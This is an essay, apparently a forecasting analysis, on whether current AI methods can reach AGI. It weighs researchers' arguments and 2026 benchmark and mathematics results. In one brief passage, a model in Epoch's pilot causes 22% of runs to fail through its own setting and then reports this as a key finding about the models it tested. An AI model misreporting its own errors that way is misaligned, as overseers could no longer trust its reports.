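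| What a worker picks up on the job | Fixed network with notes | Network that changes its weights |
|---|---|---|
| A client wants prices in euros | One line is enough | Possible, but hardly worth the trouble |
| Ten years of letters from that client | Must search them or rely on a summary | Could absorb patterns that nobody wrote down |
| The sound a machine makes before it fails | Words describe it poorly | Could learn it from enough recordings |

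Suppose an agent processes 500,000 words a day and its network can take in a million at once. After a working year of 250 days, less than 1% of those words fit in its context. The agent has to work from summaries, which leave out whatever seemed unimportant at the time. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 exchange with Tsvi, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski gave the example of the language model Claude playing the video game Pokémon. Claude had to keep summarising its context to free up space, so it couldn't see that it was going round in circles. Demski expected longer contexts to help a lot.

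In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder, gives an example of a problem that longer contexts don't obviously solve. He describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to do it by watching their feet. Their brains replace a habit that had worked for decades. A fixed network keeps the old habit in its weights, and notes in its context have to override it every time.

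A network with fixed weights could, in principle, still learn. A computer's processor never changes, yet it can run software that learns, because the changes are stored in memory. A fixed network that writes and runs programs could even train a second network on the first one's experience. The doubts are about whether this would work reliably and at a reasonable cost.

Developers can't simply leave training switched on, because of a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In the simplest kind of training, each weight w changes by the rule

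w ← w − αg,

where g measures how the error depends on that weight and α is the step size. A single new example moves a great many weights at once, including some that hold unrelated knowledge. Sutton calls this "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size and have the system learn those step sizes too, so that weights holding settled knowledge barely move. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because a network uses up the random variety it starts with.

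Sutton and Javed hope to combine these ideas in the next couple of years. Javed thinks a developer would have to train a new model from scratch because the ideas can't be added to an existing one. A cruder method already works at the coding company Cursor, which collects data from many users of its autocomplete tool and updates the model in batches. Javed accepts that this is continual learning, but finds it inefficient for someone who wants to teach their own copy something specific.

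Batch updates could give a model knowledge that many users share, perhaps after a delay. They help much less with a job that depends on unwritten knowledge specific to one office. That makes continual learning look like an engineering problem, but it could hold back the automation of many jobs until somebody solves it.

### How much data learning takes

People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, Sutskever told Patel that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less than the model, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes AI makes.

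In an interview reported by 杨 (2026), *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, LeCun argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He compares the amount of data in training text with the amount a young child takes in through sight. The text contains 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or roughly words, at about three bytes each, which makes something like 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, which also comes to over 100 terabytes.

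If he is right about the quantities, children learn from a lot of data, though little of it is text. But bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, since each moment of vision largely repeats the one before. People who are blind from birth also grow up without any of this visual data and are no less intelligent, so it can't be essential in itself.

People may need so few examples because evolution built useful knowledge into the brain. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years, but doubts it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. If people still learn those skills faster and more reliably than machines, they may have a better learning algorithm. He thinks this shows that a better method exists, although he warns that neurons may do more computation than researchers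 assume.

Demski's main evidence that the gap can close is the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much language as a person encounters growing up. Its larger track allows 100 million words, about 1/200,000 of LeCun's lower figure. With some design changes and repeated passes over the same text, entrants matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Tsvi was unimpressed because GPT-2 is far worse than a modern model. Demski replied that he had once thought such networks couldn't learn language from so little text, and that the entrants had small budgets. BabyLM counts against a limit in principle, but nobody has matched a leading model with the same methods.

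Developers can also work around slow learning, because once one system has learned a skill, every copy can have it. This works where a system can practice easily, as in programming, where a computer can check each attempt. It doesn't work when there are too few examples to learn from, as with a disease that has only thirty known cases.

Sutton calls training on artificial data "a big mistake", because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Javed adds that people still have to make the artificial data and decide which are good. His objection is weaker if AI systems can take over that work, and he doesn't show that they can't.

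Reinforcement learning is also wasteful. In its simplest form, as Sutskever explained, a model may take thousands of steps before it produces an answer, and it learns nothing until that answer is scored. A value function, which estimates how well the model is doing before it finishes, would let it learn sooner. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks value functions will make training more efficient, but he also thinks anything they can do is possible without them, just more slowly. He considers another problem more fundamental.

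### Unfamiliar situations

Sutskever's deeper complaint is that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are an extreme version of the first. He suspects that companies design training tasks with public tests in mind, which would explain why models do well on the tests but make baffling mistakes at work. He had seen a model introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

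Patel thought developers could either keep adding training tasks until they covered everything that matters, or find a method that carries learning over from one task to another. The first approach uses scale to work around the weakness, and would be enough if the important tasks are few or similar. Sutskever favours the second. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected another age of research to follow. He didn't believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. Showing that a new idea works might not require the largest computers, since AlexNet ran on two graphics chips and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

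Demski had noticed a similar weakness in mathematics. A language model could explain category theory, an abstract branch of the subject, as well as a textbook. But when he asked it to apply the ideas in a slightly unusual way, it made basic mistakes, and its attempted proofs of new theorems usually assumed what they were meant to prove. Demski thought this might be a fault of training, because models learn to give people what they ask for and so respond to a request for a proof with something that looks like one. He also considered that models might only be able to fill in gaps between examples they have seen.

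In mathematics, events have favoured the first explanation. In August 2026, Zvi recalled in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that people used to gloat about how bad language models were at mathematics.

A commenter on the dialogue thought Tsvi should have stressed agency, the ability to get things done, because Claude had run a vending-machine business worse than a high-school student would. The commenter promised to reconsider if AI could do realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes demonstrations of AI completing tasks that would take people months or years.

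Redwood's title refers only to tasks whose results are easy to check, which also makes them the easiest to train on. The demonstrations came after Sutskever's complaint and weaken it, but skill at checkable work might still not carry over to management or scientific judgement.

### Predicting what the world will do

A world model predicts what will happen after an action. A system with one can compare several actions before choosing, and LeCun thinks intelligence depends on this ability. In an April 2026 lecture covered by Brown University (2026), he argued that such models must learn from images, video, sound and other noisy data, and called the industry's bet on language models "complete BS".

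Text is easier to predict than video because a language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, while nobody can list every possible next second of a street scene. A network that tries to predict each pixel wastes computation on details such as the movement of leaves. LeCun proposes predicting a more abstract description that leaves out such details. He uses neural networks for this too, so he objects to how developers train them and on what data.

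IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, speaking in Seoul in October 2026, pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. Sutskever had already answered a version of this argument. He said that as a five-year-old excited about cars, he could probably recognise them well enough to drive. A teenager therefore already has excellent vision before the first lesson, and may owe much of it to evolution.

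Sutton objects that language models predict what a person would say, not what will happen. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because text includes laboratory results, chess games and error messages, and a network has to model what a program does in order to predict its output. Reinforcement learning also lets a model act, see the result and learn from it during training.

Patel asked why the goals that work in mathematics couldn't extend to other fields. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can calculate the consequences of each step, whereas it has to learn how the physical world behaves. In 2026 he said there were no instances in AI of a system learning a model and then planning with it, though he allowed that somebody might find an odd counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, looks like one. It learned to predict the aspects of future positions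 in Go and chess that were relevant to planning, without having the rules built in, and planned by searching through those predictions.

Javed's narrower version is harder to dismiss. He thinks current systems can't discover abstractions and plan with them the way people do. People plan at many levels, using ideas they have formed themselves. Someone flying to another city, for example, thinks about airports and tickets and ignores the muscles they will use to get there.

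LeCun hasn't changed his mind. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as saying in May 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that at a conference that year he called language models essentially useless for real signals such as video and industrial sensors. But in Seoul he said that they excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are more predictable. How much this weakness matters depends on the threshold chosen, because a poor grasp of the physical world is a serious obstacle to AI that can do every task, but much less of one to AI that can do remote jobs or AI research.

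Sutton has become slightly less critical of language models. In 2025 he told Patel that they start in the wrong place because they have no goal. In 2026 he called them an amazing scientific breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence, and Javed said developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, provided the model kept learning afterwards.

### Inventing concepts

Tsvi (TsviBT) thinks the most important thing current systems lack is the ability to form new concepts. In his 2023 essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he accepts that language models can combine their concepts in new ways. But he argues that the concepts don't grow or change to fit new situations, so models can't grasp some analogies that a person would. He says more training adds concepts, but mostly ones already in the data, and he doesn't expect continual training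 of the same kind to fix this.

In the 2025 dialogue he used the example of a chair. A child works out largely alone what a chair is, then attaches the word to the idea, whereas a language model gets the idea from people's writing. That writing seldom shows how the writers arrived at their ideas. Mathematicians publish the proof and leave out the false starts, so a model trained on their papers learns what they proved but very little about how they found it.

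Demski answered with an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write the function's code, which it had never seen. Demski thought this showed a little creativity, but Tsvi thought the model had only attached a label to ideas it already had. Demski then worried that people would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet.

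Steven Byrnes raised a similar doubt in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he argued that people developed language, science and technology without examples to copy. He thinks the brain does this with a fairly simple learning algorithm that language models lack. His example shows that such an algorithm is possible, but those inventions took billions of people and many thousands of years, and one person growing up alone would invent very little. A fair test would give a large population of AI systems a long time to build on each other's work.

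Tsvi made some predictions that are easier to check. He didn't expect language models, in the next few years, to independently come up with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as human ones, to do insightful science on their own, or to match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. The mathematical results of 2026 are some evidence against the second prediction. They are weaker evidence against the first, because a system can prove a theorem without inventing a useful concept. After an AI system solved the Jacobian conjecture, the mathematician Akhil Mathew told Fortune (2026) that people could check the result but would like "to be able to tell a story".

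Nobody has shown that neural networks can't invent concepts. Reinforcement learning can reward any new idea that helps to solve a problem, and AlphaZero developed its own style of chess from the rules alone. The difficulty is getting feedback, because it may take decades to find out whether a scientific concept is useful, far longer than a game of chess.

### Tsvi's hidden premise

Even if all these gaps are real, they may not last long. Many people expect them to close because AI keeps improving, and Tsvi tried to set out their reasoning. AI can now do many tasks it couldn't do before. It may still be much worse at truly novel ones, but the improvement so far suggests that current research will soon produce AI that succeeds at those too.

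The last step needs a premise that people rarely state. They might be assuming that success has been spreading to more creative tasks and will continue to, that AI doesn't have to be creative because it can help human researchers get to creative AI, or that current AI is already creative. Tsvi wanted people to say which premise they meant and defend it.

He had explained in 2023 why he didn't find the improvement convincing by itself. If a person talks sensibly about category theory, listeners can infer that the person understands it and could use it in a new setting. That inference fails for a system whose training rewards tasks that are quick, easy to score and well represented in the data. Tsvi also thinks people drew only one of the two conclusions they should have when language models did impressive things. They concluded that the models were surprisingly intelligent, but not that those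 things take less general intelligence than everyone had thought.

Passing an exam is weaker evidence of general intelligence if systems without it are also likely to pass. Suppose someone thinks a system has a 5% chance of being generally intelligent, and that a generally intelligent system would have a 90% chance of passing a certain exam while any other system would have a 1% chance. If the system passes, the probability that it is generally intelligent rises to 83%. If other systems actually have a 50% chance of passing, the same result raises it to only about 9%.

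Tsvi is just as wary of the idea that AGI needs only one more ingredient, such as memory or continual learning, because the first working version of an idea is rarely the most powerful one. For instance, playing against a copy of itself helped AlphaZero master board games, but the play that children learn from is much richer. Tsvi also argues that the lack of a visible obstacle doesn't mean something will work, using the example of bridges, which stand because engineers know how to make them stand.

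### Demski's defence

Demski began the dialogue by giving roughly even odds, at one point 60%, to superintelligence by 2030. He first argued that it would be odd for progress to stop right at the human level, since each GPT model seemed a few school years ahead of the last. Tsvi replied that this wouldn't be odd, because the models learn from human writing. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had put it.

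His better argument was that developers had already raised that ceiling twice. Pretraining alone is limited by what people have written in large quantities. In 2022 developers added training on human ratings, which moved the ceiling towards what people can *recognise* as good. In 2024 they added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which moved it towards whatever a test can measure, including performance far above the human level.

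A listener at an earlier debate between the two had objected that for every weakness Demski could explain away, another would turn up. Demski agreed that this might happen but didn't think it mattered much, because researchers who fail can try again, and they only need AI that is good enough at research to help fix the remaining weaknesses. He thought AI had long been held back more by a shortage of implementation than by a shortage of ideas. A professor's idea might take generations of graduate students thirty years to implement, and AI might cut that to weeks.

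Tsvi agreed that AI would speed up research, but doubted it would more than double the speed of research that leads to AGI. He thought the necessary ideas were of a kind most people never have, and that the leading companies weren't looking for them. He compared forecasts based on current progress to noticing that carriages had gone from one horse to two, four and eight, and predicting that horses would soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that much more powerful, but only after people invented other ways to move them.

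Much of this disagreement fits Toby Ord's distinction between steady improvement and rare creative ideas. Money, chips and staff speed up steady improvement fairly dependably. They may do much less for rare ideas, and a long run of steady progress doesn't show how many of those ideas are still missing. Demski questioned whether AI depends on rare ideas, arguing that rocket engineers may improve an engine several times in a career without being geniuses, and that AI researchers can test their ideas unusually quickly.

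By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30%. Major changes in training had come only about once every two years, so he expected one or two more before AI started to help substantially. Either those changes would have to be enough, or scaling would have to succeed before the money ran short around 2028. He still thought that if AI could reliably write code and do routine mathematics by 2027, people might be able to use it to build superintelligence within a few more years. Results from 2026 suggest this condition is being met early.

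Tsvi did better at showing that Demski's original confidence lacked support than at defending his own low estimate. He argued that people don't know how many ideas are missing, so they should spread their probability over a long period. But he also put the chance of AGI by 2030 at around 0.5 to 1%. As the dark room example showed, a figure that low requires positive evidence that important ideas are missing, not just ignorance. The strongest evidence he offered was a list of things that language models did badly in 2025.

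### Barriers that have already fallen

Models can now do several of the things on such lists. Demski noted that they once did badly on HellaSwag, a test that requires some physical common sense, and later almost mastered it. Progress in mathematics and on long software tasks came later. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence forecast the year's progress on software tasks, and *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that this forecast already looked too cautious by early March. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that many experts who had been sceptical of short timelines in 2025 changed their minds at about the same time.

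These advances came from Todd's four drivers (more pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software), and none required developers to abandon large neural networks. Sceptics can answer that reinforcement learning on checkable problems was a new idea, and that Sutskever's age of research might look much like this to outsiders.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that exactly one of five alleged gaps is essential and will outlast the current paradigm. Each gap is equally likely to be the essential one, and any that aren't essential will close soon. After three have closed, the chance that any gap is essential falls from 50% to about 29%, but the chance for each of the remaining two rises from 10% to about 14%. It is therefore reasonable to become more optimistic about the paradigm as a whole while worrying more about the gaps that remain, such as continual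 learning or concept invention.

AI could change the speed of research even if some gaps remain. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a 2025 post, separates whether language models can become AGI from whether they can automate the research that improves them. They might automate that research without becoming AGI, but they could then end up improving only their own kind of system, which is what Tsvi expects.

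Continued success could even delay a better method. New methods often perform worse than mature ones at first, and Javed thinks companies that depend on selling language models can't easily switch to a weaker method. If he is right, the leading companies will keep reporting gains, whether or not their methods can reach AGI.

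## Test results and solved problems as evidence of generality

By December 2026, AI systems had passed tests designed to expose narrowness and settled mathematical questions that experts had worked on for decades. But they still couldn't do a research organisation's ordinary work to the standard it expects of its staff, and many miscounted coffee mugs in a photograph.

### Games without instructions

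In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. Specialist knowledge doesn't help, and neither do memorised answers, because each puzzle has its own rule. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models did badly until developers let them reason at length before answering. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%.

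The foundation, which runs the tests, suspects that some of the progress on these two versions came from the shortcut of training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of them, check the solutions by computer and train on the reasoning that worked. One hint of this is that Google's Gemini 3 matched numbers to the colours that ARC-AGI uses, although its prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colour code.

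ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven controls. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trial and error scores poorly. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. The leading models scored below 1%.

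That changed within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% respectively, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives a score of 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

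ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI learned to finish the games. But on the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and that median included only people who had completed the level. This result is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's claim in the spring that language models "remain bound to task-specific training". A company could have trained its model on thousands of home-made games, but the test games were meant to differ from each other and from existing games. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life.

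### Why one model gets two scores

The two setups differ in what the model keeps between moves. On the standard one, it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and the rest of its reasoning disappears after each action. The adapted setup preserves that reasoning and compresses the older parts of a long session. GPT-6 Astra's results show how much this matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
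|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both columns describe the same network, so it can evidently work out the games, but it is much worse at choosing what to write down.

People have argued about which score is fair since the summer, when an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 7.8% on the standard setup. According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that a benchmark always measures the software around a model as well. The adapted score is the fairer one to compare with human results, since the human players could remember their earlier moves. ARC Prize reports both scores. It keeps the standard setup because that setup treats every company's model alike, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with those conditions.

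The lower score may be more useful for forecasting the automation of jobs. The system can keep most of its reasoning for the length of a game but not for a year of work, so an AI employee would have to rely on notes unless developers solve continual learning. Note-taking seems to be improving quickly, though, since the score rose from 7.8% to 79% between models released in the same year.

### Problems nobody had solved

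An open problem has one advantage over any test: the answer can't have leaked into the training data, because nobody has it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases, with an average of about three hours of ordinary computing per problem. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the papers cover roughly one in eleven.

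One of the papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The spacing depends on the points where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians knew that these points lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Nobody had ruled out more than a sliver at the edges. OpenAI's model ruled out an eighth of the strip on each side. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with internal Claude models, proved the whole hypothesis. The announcement was four pages long (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*) and came with 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

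The local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, came in between. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents a proof that its models found on 18 October and formalized in Lean the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle, and human mathematicians proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

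The most surprising result was in computer science, where OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that even the best method would need at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core of this method with no human input. Many researchers had relied on the hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard, so a system that only repeated what experts write would have been more likely to assume it than to refute it.

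On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule for transforming the points of a space, here one with infinitely many dimensions. The problem asks whether every operator of a standard, well-behaved kind must map some smaller closed part of the space into itself, apart from the part containing only zero. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, Claude answered no by building an operator that maps no such part into itself.

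Companies choose which successes to announce, so a count based on an independent list is more informative. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Ranking by mentions also guards against counting trivial results. This is a danger in software security, where *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that records of flaws attackers had exploited were growing much more slowly than records of all known flaws.

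### Are these new ideas?

Some of the mathematicians' reactions in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) bear on the common view that language models can only rearrange what people have already written. Roman Sauer found a favourite trick, replacing a curved space with an object from another branch of mathematics, in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two unrelated problems. Reusing a trick is rearrangement in a sense, but Sauer also recalled the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks each and apply them again and again.

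The paper on the Riemann strip similarly describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) was more generous in *The Mathocalypse*, where he expected that mathematicians who understood the papers' "clever new ideas" would be able to do all sorts of new things with them.

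So the claim that current systems can't produce new ideas is now wrong, unless "new idea" excludes most of what mathematicians publish. Tsvi's narrower question of whether they can form new concepts is still open, because people posed all these famous problems in terms that people had invented. Mathematicians organising their own work around definitions that first appeared in an AI's paper would be better evidence, but two months is too short a time to see that.

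### Is mathematics a special case?

According to the ARC Prize Foundation, today's reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying network has enough knowledge of it and the field provides exact feedback on what is correct. Mathematics meets both conditions. The feedback helps train the models and later separates proofs from failed attempts, so OpenAI could publish 372 results and drop the other 3,600 or so. In a field without such a filter, somebody would have to read everything to find the good tenth. Formal checking can't be the whole explanation, since only 42% of the October results came with complete Lean proofs.

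AI has solved many kinds of mathematical problems. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) said that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from problems posed by Paul Erdős. Two months later, they covered most broad areas of mathematics. AI's results also go beyond counterexamples, which according to djbinder made up a fifth of its results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

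A model that leads in one field where answers can be checked won't necessarily lead in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software on Epoch AI's indices, which combine many benchmarks. How well a model does in a field probably depends on what its developers chose to train it on, as well as on the field itself.

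The results in mathematics therefore show that current methods can far outperform people where feedback is exact. Researchers have to test these methods on work without such feedback to learn how much of that ability carries over.

### Doing a research organisation's work

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research and analysing data, and reported the results in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Graders marked the work by hand against a list of what Epoch expects from its staff. A score of 100% on a task means that Epoch could hand that task over to the model. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, according to the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

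The two best models in that round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 17 points more for Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

A model that scores 65% may have met the easier requirements first, so its score doesn't mean it is 65% of the way to automation. Hong and colleagues give the example of a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported this as a key finding about the models it was testing. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that called for judgement.

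Models showed similar weaknesses in the November round. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This last result may be the most important for generality, because a system without a proof checker has to rely on its own judgment of quality.

This is a small study of one organisation, and its design makes complete success hard to detect. Epoch removed a chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the claim that no model passed any task applies only to the tasks that remained. The scores are also changing fast. Fable's score rose by 17 points between reports published three weeks apart, if the two rounds are comparable.

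### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, tests for the opposite kind of failure, using questions that almost anyone can answer. Each takes a person about a minute, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model had failed it and at least three of four people had solved it. They then added three close variants of each, giving 136 families of four, or 544 questions.

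The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on the strictest score.

Some of the drop occurs because even rare errors add up over 16 answers. About 2.2% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers were wrong. If those errors had fallen at random, it would have answered all 16 correctly in only 70% of families. It did so in 92%, because it got about a dozen of the 544 questions wrong almost every time and answered nearly all the others reliably.

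On the original version of each question, one person working alone was right 91% of the time, below the leading models' single-try scores. Nobody gave people the variants or made them repeat the test, so the 86% has no human equivalent, and the results don't show that people are more reliable. Because the questions were chosen to make models fail, the scores also don't show how often models make mistakes in ordinary use.

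People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy, and visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Extra reasoning, one of the four drivers of recent progress, hardly helped with these visual tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical questions but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Better training on images might help more.

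A few persistent errors matter more in some jobs than in others. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, but it can still do the job if it notices and corrects its mistakes. In Epoch's pilot experiment, the model had evidence of its mistake but misread it.

### What a perfect score leaves open

A score of 100% shows that a system can do at least what the test requires, but not how much more it can do or how much more AGI would require. Measurements of time horizons have a version of this problem, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

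The way people choose tests adds to the problem. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so its designers target a known weakness. Developers then work on that weakness, the score rises, and the designers look for another. This cycle could continue for a long time if AI has many weaknesses or end soon if it has few, and the scores would look much the same in both cases. How long each version lasts may be more informative than the scores. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, while ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to nearly 100% on the adapted setup in about six months.

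The business scholar Ethan Mollick counts AI as AGI if it can match most experts in most kinds of intellectual work that people do on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that the model is only "almost" there, because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. No fixed test can show whether those are the last few gaps or whether there are many more.

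A result would discriminate better if it were likely on one view of current systems and unlikely on another. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views. On the first, current methods generalise broadly. On the second, they excel only where feedback is exact. The table uses invented chances to show how far different results should move that person:

| Result | Chance on the first view | Chance on the second view | Probability of the first view afterwards |
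|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves another famous theorem | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| AI masters a new puzzle series within a year | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| AI matches new recruits in randomly chosen office jobs | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| AI fails to match them | 40% | 95% | 30% |

Proving the theorem would be a greater achievement than doing three months of decent office work, but it would barely change how likely each view is, because both predict it.

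For the office trial, the organisers would draw perhaps twenty computer-based occupations at random after the developer had finished training the model. This would prevent the organisers from picking jobs that AI does badly and the developer from training the model for the chosen jobs. The model and some newly hired people would then spend three months in the same workplaces, with the same files, colleagues and criticism. Managers would grade the work without knowing who had done it, and the organisers would count every failed attempt. They would also compare the third month with the first to see whether the model had learned the unwritten parts of the job as the recruits had.

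In June, 30 mathematicians took a small step in this direction when they met at Harvard to hand-grade AI systems' answers to ten problems. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten got a passing grade across four systems. The office trial would need many more graders and far more money, and the developer would probably release a better model before the trial ended.

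## Extrapolating measured trends in capability

A forecaster who can't wait for a large workplace trial can look at how fast test results have been improving and extend the line. This takes three numbers: the level AI has reached, how quickly that level is rising, and the level that counts as the finish. If a measure now stands at H and doubles every d months, it will reach a target T after

d × log₂(T / H)

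months, provided that the doubling time doesn't change. Researchers can estimate H and d from tests. Nobody has measured T for AGI, so forecasters have to choose it themselves, and the date depends on their choice.

### Timing tasks with people

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR uses over a hundred tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts every task six times.

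For each model, the researchers fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where t is the time the task takes a person and b controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. If h is two hours and b is 1, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

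A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

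The people METR timed were also new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer or new employee could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the code might need much less time. The task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

### From 27 hours to a date

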